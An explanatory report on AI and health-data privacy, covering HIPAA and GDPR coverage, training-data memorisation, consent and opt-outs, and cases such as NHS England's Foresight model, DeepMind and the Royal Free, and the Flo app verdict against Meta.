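# Privacy Risks of AI in Health Care: Data Collection, Third-Party Access, Breaches and Fake Patient Images

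## What counts as health data, and how does AI put its privacy at risk?

Health data is information about a person's physical or mental health, including the care that person receives. Hospitals, insurers, laboratories and app makers all hold some of it. Developers train medical AI systems on the records and scans of past patients, and clinics then feed the finished systems data about new patients to get a diagnosis, a risk score or a draft note. Both uses pass health data to people and machines that had no part in the patient's care.

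### Kinds of health data

The most orderly kind of health data is the coded record, in which diagnoses, procedures, drugs and laboratory tests have standard codes and a patient's history is a dated sequence of them. Some developers now build foundation models (large models that they train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) using only these sequences. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes the input as a sequence of codes with markers for the time between them. A few codes are enough to record HIV, alcohol abuse and a stay on a psychiatric ward, even though the sequence looks impersonal.

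Clinicians also write free text in referral letters, radiology reports and discharge summaries. These notes hold details that the codes leave out, such as a remark about a patient's marriage or job, and a name can appear anywhere in them.

A scan comes with metadata, which usually includes the patient's name. Deleting the metadata does not make the image anonymous. Images without obvious identifiers "can still carry patient-specific information", Li Xiong, a computer scientist at Emory University, warns in *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, a 2026 article from the Radiological Society of North America. A brain MRI, for instance, can show the shape of the face.

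Genomes reveal inherited traits, so they also reveal information about relatives who never gave a sample. Apps and wearables record sleep, heart rate, blood sugar or menstrual cycles. Chatbots also collect conversations. *Generative AI in Medical Practice* (Chen and Esmaeilzadeh, 2024) classes virtual health assistants as a separate type of medical AI that takes a patient's own words as input.

Health data has no clear limit, because ordinary data can reveal medical facts. In *Privacy in the Age of Medical Big Data*, the legal scholars Price and Cohen (2019) cite a shopper whose purchases at the retailer Target revealed her pregnancy without any involvement from a clinic.

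### Whom the law covers

Whether American law protects health data depends first on who holds it. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to "covered entities". HHS, the US health department, lists three kinds: health plans, including insurers and Medicare; clearinghouses, which convert health information into standard formats; and providers such as doctors, clinics and pharmacies, if they send information electronically in certain standard transactions. Identifiable health data held by these entities is called "protected health information".

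A business associate is a company that handles protected health information for a covered entity. The two must sign a contract that describes the work and requires the company to follow HIPAA's rules. The company is also directly liable for violating some of those rules. CMS's *Are You a Covered Entity?*, a guide from the agency that runs Medicare, gives the example of a firm that processes claims for a health plan. A vendor whose AI analyzes X-rays for a hospital is in a similar position.

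HIPAA applies only to covered entities and their business associates. A blood-sugar reading in a clinic's records is protected health information, while the same reading in an app that the patient downloaded generally is not. Price and Cohen point out that data can also lose protection when patients share it. HIPAA entitles patients to a copy of their records, but if they give it to a friend or an app company, the law does not restrict what the recipient does with it unless the recipient is also a covered entity or business associate. In their judgement, most health data falls outside HIPAA.

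Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *Chapter I General provisions*, defines "data concerning health" as personal data about physical or mental health that reveals something about a person's health status. The definition applies whether a hospital or a game company holds the data. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the "controller", and one that processes it on the controller's behalf is a "processor". Health and genetic data belong to the GDPR's special categories, and *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits processing them unless an exception applies. The exceptions are broad. *GDPR Article 9*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists explicit consent, health care, public health and research among them. In practice, organisations can process the data if they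 have a recognised reason.

### One X-ray, from the clinic to a vendor's server

An invented example can show where a patient's data goes. Anna is 46 and has had a cough for six weeks, so her doctor sends her for a chest X-ray. The X-ray file contains the image and, in its metadata, her name, her date of birth and the date of the scan. The radiographer, the radiologist, her doctor and the technicians who run the image archive can all open the file and see her name. The radiologist's report mentions tuberculosis, and a clerk turns the finding into a code, which the insurer receives with the bill.

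All of that is primary use. The European Health Data Space, a 2025 EU regulation on access to health records, defines primary use as processing health data to provide care to the person concerned, and for related administration and reimbursement. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025) reproduces the text.

Two years later, the hospital joins a project to build an AI system that finds tuberculosis on X-rays, and it copies 200,000 old scans, including Anna's, into a training set. This is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. The European Parliament's *European Health Data Space*, a summary of the regulation, gives research, innovation, policymaking and official statistics as examples. Staff remove the names before the copy leaves the hospital. The developer's engineers, and any contractors who label the images, still see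 Anna's lungs, age, sex and diagnosis.

How well this hides her depends partly on what the hospital keeps. If it replaces her name with a code and holds a separate list that links codes to patients, the data is pseudonymised, which means the hospital can look her up but the developer cannot. De-identification is the wider term for removing or altering details so that a record can't easily be linked to a person. One method under HIPAA is to delete 18 specified identifiers, including names and email addresses. *Big data for bipolar disorder*, a 2016 article, notes that de-identified data falls outside US federal privacy law and that companies sell it.

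Under the EU's GDPR, by contrast, data remains personal as long as it relates to someone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. That definition is now under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on amending the data protection rules. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations between the EU institutions come next.

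In the next step, training, software repeatedly runs the scans through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the radiologists' diagnoses. The finished model is a file of those numbers. It doesn't store Anna's scan as an image, but the parameters can retain information about individual records as well as general patterns. Researchers call this memorisation, and someone who can query the model may be able to extract some of that information.

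It is hard to tell whether a model has memorised a patient's data or is applying medical knowledge. In an example from Tonekaboni and colleagues, a model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data. The output is the same in both cases, but only the second reveals a patient's diagnosis.

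The developer then sells the model to a clinic in another state. The clinic sends a new patient's X-ray to the vendor's server, where the model computes a score and returns it. The vendor's system has to handle the scan, its support staff may be able to open it, and a cloud company may own the server. Scoring the scan doesn't change the model's parameters, but if the contract lets the vendor keep incoming scans, they can go into the next training set. AI can therefore expose the data of patients it is used on, as well as patients like Anna, whose data was used for training although no AI ever examined her.

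### Two definitions of a privacy harm

*Not the doctor's business*, an article on medical privacy, uses a common definition: people lose privacy when others access personal information that they have good reason to keep to themselves or share only with a trusted few. A breach is the disclosure of something confidential. By this definition, Anna loses some privacy when the insurer's clerk recognises her name, but little or none when an engineer sees an anonymous image of her lungs. The article also recommends that doctors collect less information and use sensitive information only for treatment.

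In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. Under her theory of contextual integrity, a flow is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting. In an example from *6.6.3 Privacy*, a section of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company.

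Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type of information, and "transmission principle", the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidence, sale or legal compulsion. When Anna had her X-ray, the clinic sent her scan to a radiologist in confidence. In the training project the subject and the scan are the same, but the recipient is a software company and the condition is a contract that Anna has never seen. That change is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the new flow is wrong. Nissenbaum starts by presuming that established norms are right, then compares the old practice with the new one on three counts: the interests of those affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting, which in medicine include curing disease and preventing contagion.

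The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about reporting tuberculosis. If Anna's doctor reports her infection to the public health authority against her wishes, she loses privacy on the access view, perhaps for a good reason. On Nissenbaum's view, the report may not violate her privacy, since such sharing serves the purpose of health care. The views can also differ on AI training. If a company processes thousands of scans without any employee looking at one, no privacy is lost on the access view, but the flow of data can still break the norms under which patients gave it.

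Nissenbaum discusses several of her account's weak points. One is that established norms may simply be the ones that suit the powerful, though she hopes the three-part comparison will expose this. A gap that matters more for AI is that the account has no parameter for how information is used. Suppose Anna's hospital itself trains a model on her scan, using its own computers. The recipient and the type of information are the same, but the use is new. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Since training is nearly always a new use of old data, the theory seems to need the addition.

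Price and Cohen distinguish being harmed from being wronged. They imagine an organisation abroad that collects the data on someone's phone, including photographs of an embarrassing ailment, finds it worthless and deletes it. The owner never finds out and suffers no consequence, yet many people would say the intrusion alone wronged the owner. Much of what happens to records in AI training is similar, which is one reason people disagree about how serious it is.

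### What patients stand to lose

Leaked health data can also expose patients to stigma, which is much stronger for some conditions than for others. When Tonekaboni and colleagues test models for leaks, they treat infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental illness as the high-risk categories. Most patients would mind much more if their social circle learned of an HIV diagnosis than of a low white-cell count.

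Writers on the subject most often warn of discrimination by insurers and employers. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a 2025 review, cites about two dozen works on it. The review adds that removing names does not end the danger, because a finding about a group can be used against members who never took part in the research. Article 54 of the European Health Data Space regulation (EUR-Lex) forbids those who obtain data for secondary use from basing job offers, insurance terms or loan conditions on it, or using it for marketing.

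Health data can also put a patient in legal danger. According to Price and Cohen, HIPAA allows protected health information to be used for law enforcement, among other purposes, so a note about illegal drugs may in some circumstances end up with the police. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, another 2025 review, describes the worry that people who steal health data could make patients pay ransoms, and that governments could use chatbot data to control or suppress people.

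Finally, Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to the next or seek no help, and that this endangers others as well. A patient with a contagious disease like Anna's, for example, could infect other people. The direct evidence here is weaker than the argument. In *Patient Perspectives on Health Data Privacy and Implications for Adverse Drug Event*, an interview study, one participant said they might withhold medical information from a provider they did not trust, which describes possible behavior rather than something the participant had done.

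### Old risks and new ones

Most of these dangers are older than AI. Hospitals were losing files and insurers were misusing them long before anyone trained a model. Price and Cohen claim that large data collections make existing risks worse, because they tend to increase the number of people affected and the severity of the effects, and they make it harder for individuals to protect themselves. Trained models, however, are a new source of leaks. Michail Klontzas, a radiologist at the University of Crete, argues in the RSNA article that privacy work in imaging must therefore cover the security of the models as well as the metadata. The risks from chatbots and fabricated images are partly new, since people have always confided in strangers and forged documents, but AI has made both easier.

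| Risk | What AI changes | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of records beyond care | Enlarges an old risk: training takes very large collections | Why does medical AI need so many patients' records, and who permits their use? |
| Access by outside companies | Enlarges an old risk: vendors build and host the systems | What happens when health services and apps share data with technology companies? |
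| Confiding in software | Partly new: conversation itself becomes stored health data | What happens to health information typed or spoken into AI assistants? |
| Re-identification | Enlarges an old risk: software can match records and scans at scale | Can de-identified records and scans be traced back to a person? |
| Membership inference, a test of whether someone's data trained a model | New: it needs a trained model | Can a diagnostic model reveal whose data trained it? |
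| Reproduction of training data | New: it needs a model that generates text or images | Can a generative model reproduce a patient's record or scan? |
| Breaches | Enlarges an old risk: more copies sit on more servers | Does AI make breaches of health data more likely or more damaging? |
| Fabricated scans and pictures | Partly new: forgery becomes cheap and realistic | What harm can fake scans and fake images of patients do? |

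## Why does medical AI need so many patients' records, and who permits their use?

A model that finds tuberculosis on X-rays learns from examples. A large hospital has plenty of ordinary cases but few examples of rare diseases or patients from small minorities, so developers ask for hundreds of thousands or even millions of records to get enough of them.

### Counting rare cases

If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a hospital group's 100,000 records would contain 10 cases on average, and a national collection of 50 million would contain 5,000. The hospital group's count might also vary by chance, from as few as 4 cases to as many as 17.

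Developers can't use all of these for training. They hold some back to adjust the model and others to test it on patients whose records weren't used in training. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), which used records from three American hospital systems, put 70% of each set into training, 10% into adjustment and 20% into testing. If the hospital group splits its 10 cases the same way, it has 7 for training, 1 for adjustment and 2 for testing. With two test cases, the model's measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to help a clinic decide whether to buy it. The same split leaves 1,000 test cases from the national collection. If the model catches 800 of them, its true sensitivity probably lies between 77.5% and 82.5%.

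The records contain even fewer cases from minorities. If an ethnic minority makes up 2% of patients, the hospital group will most likely have no cases of the disease among them, while the national collection should have about 100. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* (Tung, Hasnaeen and Zhao, 2025), a review of 54 articles, identified bias from unrepresentative data as one of the main problems.

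Hospitals also differ from one another, and more records from the same hospital don't solve that problem. Scanners from different manufacturers produce images with different contrast and noise, and hospitals vary in whom they scan and how they code a diagnosis. Suppose Anna's hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model trained only there may learn to recognise images from the portable machine and score them as diseased. It would pass the hospital's own test but fail at a clinic that uses a portable machine for everybody. To avoid this, the developer needs a variety of scans from many hospitals, which increases the total number of records.

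### How large the training sets are

A single hospital system has few patients with a rare disease. The federated project included only adults who went into intensive care within a day of admission. There were 22,000 at the University of Chicago, 34,495 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and 65,758 at Northwestern Medicine. If the one-in-10,000 disease were as common among these patients as elsewhere, the three groups would include about two, three and seven cases.

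National programmes and shared databases are much larger. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's breast screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms. The paper also uses HEEDB, a collection of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 1.8 million patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) lists four models trained on coded histories, with datasets ranging from 1.6 million to 55 million patients. Foresight covers nearly everyone in England, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

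| Model or collection | Data | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three US hospital systems | Intensive-care patients' records | 22,000 to 65,758 patients each | *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* |
| German screening model | Mammograms | 1.2 million images | Knolle and colleagues |
| BEHRT | Medical histories | 1.6 million patients | *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* |
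| HEEDB | Electrocardiograms, 1980s to 2025 | 1.8 million patients | Knolle and colleagues |
| CLMBR | Medical histories | 3.4 million patients | *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* |
| Med-BERT | Coded records | 28 million patients | *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* |
| MOTOR | Medical histories | 55 million patients | *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* |
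| Foresight | Admissions, vaccinations and other records | About 57 million people | NHS England |

The table alone does not prove that bigger models work better, since the models also differ in design and purpose. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* does reach that conclusion, as its title states. One of its examples is CLMBR, which learns to predict the next code in a patient's history. CLMBR improved results on several later prediction tasks, especially those with little data of their own. This suggests that a clinic that has seen few cases of a disease can benefit from the records of millions of strangers.

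### Consent, waivers and opt-outs

Knolle and colleagues write that developers rarely tell patients which model their data trained, because training usually relies on broad consent or a consent waiver.

Under specific consent, Anna's hospital would write to her about the tuberculosis project and include her scan only if she agreed. That respects her choice, but it is slow and expensive for 200,000 old scans. Some patients will have died or moved, and those who answer may be healthier or better off than those who don't. Under broad consent, the hospital asks patients once for permission to use their records in future research in general. This is cheaper, but patients agree before anyone can describe the projects.

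England has a large new scheme based on consent. A legal direction of February 2026 lets NHS England pass family doctors' (GPs') records to approved studies whose participants have explicitly agreed. NHS England will audit how each study obtained consent, according to its *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* (2026). The first three applicants were UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England, all of which recruit volunteers. *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger* (2026), from the charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), argues that GP records hold the earliest signs of disease, long before many patients reach a hospital. UK Biobank (2026) expects the records to double its recorded cases of some conditions, including asthma, dementia and depression. If so, its existing data misses about half of those cases, and a model trained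 on it would learn to classify many sick people as healthy.

A waiver of consent lets an ethics board decide in the patient's place. US research rules allow a board to waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. HIPAA sets a similar test for the use of protected health information. Boards at Chicago and Northwestern approved the federated project. Its Boston records came from a public research database whose users need credentials and must accept a data use agreement.

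In the United States, de-identified data falls outside HIPAA, so a developer may not need even a waiver to use it. European developers still need a legal ground for using pseudonymised records.

Any opt-out includes everyone who does not object, so it protects only people who know about it. The mental health records used in *Foresight* (2022), an early hospital version of the English model, come from South London and Maudsley, an NHS trust that lets every patient withdraw their de-identified data from research. A research ethics committee approved the database, and an oversight committee controls access to it.

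The European Health Data Space will turn this approach into a system for the whole EU. The regulation permits the secondary use of health data to train and test algorithms, including AI systems. A developer will apply to a national health data access body for a permit and explain why it needs the data. It will then work inside a secure computing environment, on anymised data or, if it can justify the need, on pseudonymised data. Developers may take only non-personal data out of that environment, and it is unclear whether a trained model qualifies, because it may have memorised personal data. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, although member states may make exceptions for certain public-interest work. Most of these rules are due to apply from March 2029.

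Other EU rules can encourage developers to collect either less data or more. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for its purpose. Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act, as Knolle and colleagues describe it, requires training data to reflect the geographical and contextual setting in which people will use the system. The German screening model fits this requirement well because its mammograms came from the same screening population it now serves. The two rules are compatible if the purpose requires representative data, but in practice the AI Act gives developers a reason to ask for data from more hospitals and regions, and for more details such as ethnicity. Minimisation may work better as a limit on what developers collect about each person. For example, the developer of a tuberculosis model needs Anna's scan and diagnosis, but not her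 doctor's remarks about her marriage.

### The Foresight dispute

In England, a single project called Foresight has prompted disputes over most of these questions. Foresight is an AI model that predicts a patient's next medical event from the sequence of earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. After trials in two NHS trusts (NIHR Maudsley BRC, 2025), researchers at University College London and King's College London built a national version. They trained it inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a platform where approved researchers analyse records without removing them. NHS England counts over 10 billion events in the data, from November 2018 to December 2023. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of project slides, gives about 8 billion, from eight datasets. Amazon and Databricks supplied computing power and, according to NHS England, could not see the data or the model.

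The GP records caused the trouble. The NHS had begun collecting them in 2020 for Covid-19 research and, according to the project's slides, they were available only for that purpose. In May 2025 the researchers announced a model that could forecast hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses across the population. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association (BMA, the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) had not known that the researchers were using GP data to train it.

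GPs had a legal as well as a professional stake in this. Each practice is the data controller for its patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*), so its partners decide what to share and are accountable for the decision. A practice that had released records to fight a pandemic might now have to explain to patients why those records were used to train an AI model. David Wrigley of the BMA told the doctors' magazine Pulse that he was "unclear as to whether the correct processes were followed". Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the RCGP, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England said its controls were strict but agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried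 out a review (Pulse, *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

The GP bodies were asking who had approved the new use, not alleging a leak. The fullest answer comes from medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of NHS records. It is openly hostile to the project, though much of its argument rests on published minutes. In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the Information Commissioner, the group points out that NHS England promises to put data projects before an independent advisory group, and to consult a second panel of GP representatives if the projects involve GP data. medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in the minutes of either. The GP panel had discussed a broad project on heart disease and Covid-19 in June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023 as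 part of that project, and a board at HDR UK appears to have approved it.

The wider project had been reviewed, but apparently the plan to train a general AI model had not. According to the complaint, the advisory group's minutes of 5 June 2025 record decisions to suspend Foresight and close the approval route it had used. A week later the group examined other projects that HDR UK had already approved and declined to support most of them. Those refusals are stronger evidence of a weak approval process than the campaigners' rhetoric.

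The stated purpose also affected patients who had tried to opt out. The training data excluded people who had refused to share their GP records, but ZME Science reported that this refusal did not cover hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries. England has a separate national opt-out for research and planning, which NHS England did not apply to the pandemic data. It used an exception that medConfidential accepts as legitimate for real Covid-19 work. If Foresight was not such work, the exception arguably did not apply, and the model may have learned from the records of people who had opted out.

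By the group's account, the Information Commissioner later found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller, and accepted assurances that this was a Covid-19 project. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* also quotes a paper that the researchers posted in August 2026. They had trained several versions of the model before the pause, including one on the full training set, and had measured its predictions of "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". The pandemic delayed treatment for almost every illness, so a generous reading of "indirect" would include most of medicine. A GP who signed up to Covid-19 research in 2020 is unlikely to have understood it that broadly.

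Foresight was still paused in late 2026. The researchers had not asked to export any results before the pause, and according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), nobody has since submitted the project for approval. The February 2026 direction gives the project no obvious way to resume. That scheme uses the same pandemic collection of GP data, as Pulse reported, but only for people who have given explicit consent to a study. Foresight's researchers never sought that consent from the 57 million people whose records they used.

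GPs also have their own interests in controlling the records. In May 2026 the BMA urged practices to withhold patient data from outside organisations. *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data* (Tonkin, 2026) describes this as part of collective action over the GP contract. That dispute had little to do with patients' privacy.

### Research without permission at Weill Cornell

By contrast, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York learned on 6 September 2026 that people it has not named had put patients' information into AI tools for radiology research without the patients' permission and in violation of its privacy policies. Stempniak (2026) reported this in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* after Weill Cornell published a notice on 5 November.

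The information included medical record numbers, scan identification numbers, dates and times of service, names of facilities and clinicians, diagnoses, and treatment plans. Weill Cornell stressed that patients' names, addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers were not disclosed. But record numbers and exact dates are both on HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, and anyone with access to the hospital's system could use a record number to look up the patient.

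Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. It found no evidence that unauthorised people had accessed or misused the information. The incident looks minor compared with a ransomware attack, but ethics boards and permits can only protect patients if researchers go through them, and a researcher can enter records into an AI tool in a few minutes without doing so.

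### Would fewer records do?

The best argument for very large collections is that they include patients whom smaller ones miss. One of Foresight's researchers said in Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* that national data represents minority groups and people with rare diseases, "which are often excluded from research". Relying on consent alone may not fix this, because volunteers tend to be healthier and wealthier than the public. If the records stay in a secure environment, a larger collection doesn't necessarily mean that more people see them.

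Those who want tighter limits can reply that collecting data on this scale reduces trust. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reported roughly 60,000 more opt-outs from NHS data sharing in four months, which the minister James Frith blamed on mistrust of Palantir, an American data company that works for the NHS. That is only about one person in a thousand, too few to spoil a national dataset, but the loss would matter more if it came mainly from groups that are already scarce in the data. Opting out after a model has been trained also does not remove the patient's record from it unless the model is retrained, and patients with rare conditions are among those a model is most likely to memorise.

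Many projects could also manage with fewer records if they chose them better. A developer who wants to detect the one-in-10,000 disease does not need all 50 million records. Hospitals could search their own files for the 5,000 cases and add, say, four comparison patients for each, which makes 25,000 records in all. Because a fifth of this sample is ill, the model would badly overestimate a new patient's risk unless the developer corrected for it, which statisticians know how to do. Hospitals might also train a model jointly without pooling their records, a method called federated learning. Neither method suits Foresight so well. Its builders want to predict any of 40,000 kinds of event, and they can't select cases of a disease they haven't yet thought to look for.

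Even there, adding more patients may be less useful than adding more detail about each one. NHS England calls Foresight's dataset "broad but shallow" and says the team hopes to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans. These would give the model more information about each patient but also expose more of the patient's life.

*Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) offers some evidence that medical AI can perform well with a modest number of patients' records. The project trained a small add-on to a general language model, gpt-oss-120B, using notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of about 40,000 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital. The adapted model predicted later events in the patients' notes much better than the original did, and slightly better than GPT-5, a far more general system. But the test used the same database, and gpt-oss-120B had already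 learned from an enormous amount of other text. The test also doesn't show whether records from ten million patients would have produced better results than records from 40,000. To find out, developers would have to train the same model on samples of increasing size and report where its accuracy stops improving, separately for common diseases, rare ones and minority groups. A permit body could reasonably ask for those results before it releases a whole country's records.

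## What happens when health services and apps share data with technology companies?

Hospitals often buy AI from a company or develop it with one, and the company usually needs patients' data. Health apps also pass data to technology companies, sometimes through code that users never see. After sharing the data, the hospital or app maker relies mostly on a contract to control what happens to it.

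### Five ways data reaches a company

A hospital can hire a company to process data on its behalf. The company is then a business associate under HIPAA or a processor under the GDPR. If a clinic pays a vendor to score X-rays, the clinic doesn't need a patient's permission to send her scan, because the scoring is part of her care.

In a research partnership, the company also has its own aim, usually to develop a product it can sell. The hospital supplies records and may get money or free software in return.

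Clinics and app companies may also transfer health data when they are sold. HIPAA lets a clinic pass its records to a buyer that is, or will become, a covered entity. Health apps' privacy policies often allow them to transfer users' data in a sale. If an app company goes bankrupt, the data may be among its most valuable assets. A US bankruptcy court can approve a sale that departs from the company's privacy policy after a privacy ombudsman reviews the sale.

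Data brokers buy information from many companies and resell it. HIPAA generally requires a patient's written permission before a covered entity sells protected health information, but this rule doesn't apply to de-identified records or to data from most apps.

Finally, an app or website can contain tracking code. The developer installs this ready-made software from another company, and it sends that company information about what users do.

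| Route | Who decides | How patients find out | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing contract | The hospital or clinic | Usually a general privacy notice | Little, short of going to another clinic |
| Research partnership | The hospital, often with an ethics board or permit body | A consent form, a public notice or not at all | Taking part, if the project asks for consent or honours an opt-out |
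| Takeover or bankruptcy | The owners and the buyer, sometimes a court | A notice from the company | Sometimes the transfer, by deleting an account in time |
| Data broker | The company that sells the data | Often not at all | In some places, continued storage, if they know which broker to ask |
| Tracking code | The developer of the app or website | A privacy policy, which may be wrong | Tracking, where the law requires consent; otherwise only the app itself |

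Even patients who are asked for consent may not have much of a choice. In *Integrating enterprise risk management to address AI‐related risks in healthcare*, Di Palma, Scendoni and colleagues (2025) warn that opaque algorithms and complex consent forms make it hard for patients to understand how their data will be shared.

### DeepMind and the Royal Free

In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust with three hospitals in and around London, agreed to send patients' records to Google, which owned the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app to help clinicians identify and treat acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The records covered about 1.6 million people who had attended the hospitals, had X-rays there or had blood tests in the trust's laboratories. The records identified the patients and listed their admissions, tests and results, and some included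 free-text notes. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google* (2024), the trust did not ask the patients for consent, and they did not know about the transfer at the time.

DeepMind designed the app with made-up data and then used real records to test its safety. Google gave evidence that these tests involved 200 to 300 patients. The claimant in the later lawsuit argued that they involved all 1.6 million, and the appeal judges did not need to settle the point. If Google is right, DeepMind received the records of more than 5,000 people for each patient whose records it used in testing. A working app needs data on many patients because nobody knows in advance whose kidneys will fail, but it is harder to see why a safety test would need so many.

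The contract also allowed Google and DeepMind to use the data for more than the patients' own care, including to improve the companies' commercial prospects. In January 2016 DeepMind and the trust signed a five-year memorandum in which they anticipated a "wide-ranging collaborative relationship". They had also obtained ethics approval for a project to predict kidney injury with machine learning, but DeepMind did not pursue it.

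Much of the dispute was about the term "direct care". British doctors can assume that patients agree to sharing their records with the people who treat them. The trust could rely on this implied consent only if testing an unfinished app counted as treatment. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner concluded that it did not, and that the processing had not fully complied with data protection law. DeepMind publicly accepted that it had got this wrong, and the trust gave the regulator a formal undertaking about its use of data. A law firm hired by the trust reached the opposite view in 2018 and found no breach of confidence. The National Data Guardian, an official adviser on patient confidentiality, did not accept that testing was direct care.

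The trust could have applied to share the data under Section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which allows confidential records to be shared without consent in specific circumstances, but it did not. If it had applied, someone outside the partnership would have had to consider why DeepMind needed identifiable records of 1.6 million people before the company received them.

### Why the patients could not sue together

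Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. English procedure allows this only if everyone in the group has "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides accepted that every member therefore needed a realistic chance of winning.

The judges therefore had to consider the weakest claim that anyone in the group could have. That claimant would have gone to hospital once, for nothing sensitive, and not been upset by the transfer. They might also have described the visit on social media, as in the Court of Appeal's example of someone who posts about going to Chase Farm hospital with a suspected broken leg that turns out to be bruised. English law provides a remedy for misuse of private information only when the misuse is serious enough, and this person's claim would not meet that threshold. Because one such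 claim would fail, the High Court struck out the whole action in 2023. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024.

The ruling did not make the transfer lawful, and the judges said individual patients might still sue and win if they were not too late. They also criticised Google for relying on press interviews that two patients had given for the public's benefit, when the company had used patients' data for commercial purposes without their knowledge.

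Prismall had first sued under data protection law, but dropped that claim after the UK Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Lloyd v Google*, a case about the tracking of iPhone users. The court held that compensation under the data protection act then in force required proof that each person had suffered financial loss, injury or distress. This makes large privacy claims in England hard to win. A patient whose transferred records included an HIV diagnosis might have a strong case, but would have to prove it individually, at a cost that could exceed the damages. A claim covering every patient can rely only on facts they all share, which excludes the details that make some cases serious. The Supreme Court had discussed deciding the common questions first and assessing each person's damages later, but Prismall's lawyers did not propose this.

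Training an AI model on patient data also makes harm hard to trace. If an insurer charges Anna more, she will probably never show that a copy of her X-ray on a developer's server had anything to do with it. A court that looks for financial loss will not find any, though she may still have been wronged in the sense Price and Cohen describe.

### The Flo verdict

Users of Flo, an app that tracks periods and ovulation, won a large privacy case against Meta. New users had to complete a survey, which asked whether they wanted to get pregnant, when their last period had started and how long their cycle was. Flo promised to keep such information confidential, but its app contained software development kits (SDKs), packages of ready-made code, from Meta and Google. In *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Flo recorded users'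 menstruation and pregnancy information as "custom events", which the SDKs sent to the two companies.

Meta's SDK sent nothing until the app triggered it, and Flo's developers chose which events to record. On 1 August 2025, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury nevertheless found unanimously that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded users' communications without their consent. When the judge earlier allowed the users to sue as a group, he noted evidence that Meta and Google tried to keep collecting the information even after Flo sought to remove their SDKs. The evidence at that stage also covered Meta's use of the data in its advertising business and machine learning.

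In September 2025, the judge refused Meta's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Google, Flo and the analytics company Flurry had settled, for a total of $59.5 million according to *Frasco v. Flo Health Inc* by the users' lawyers, Labaton Keller Sucharow. A hearing on whether to approve the settlements was due on 29 October 2026.

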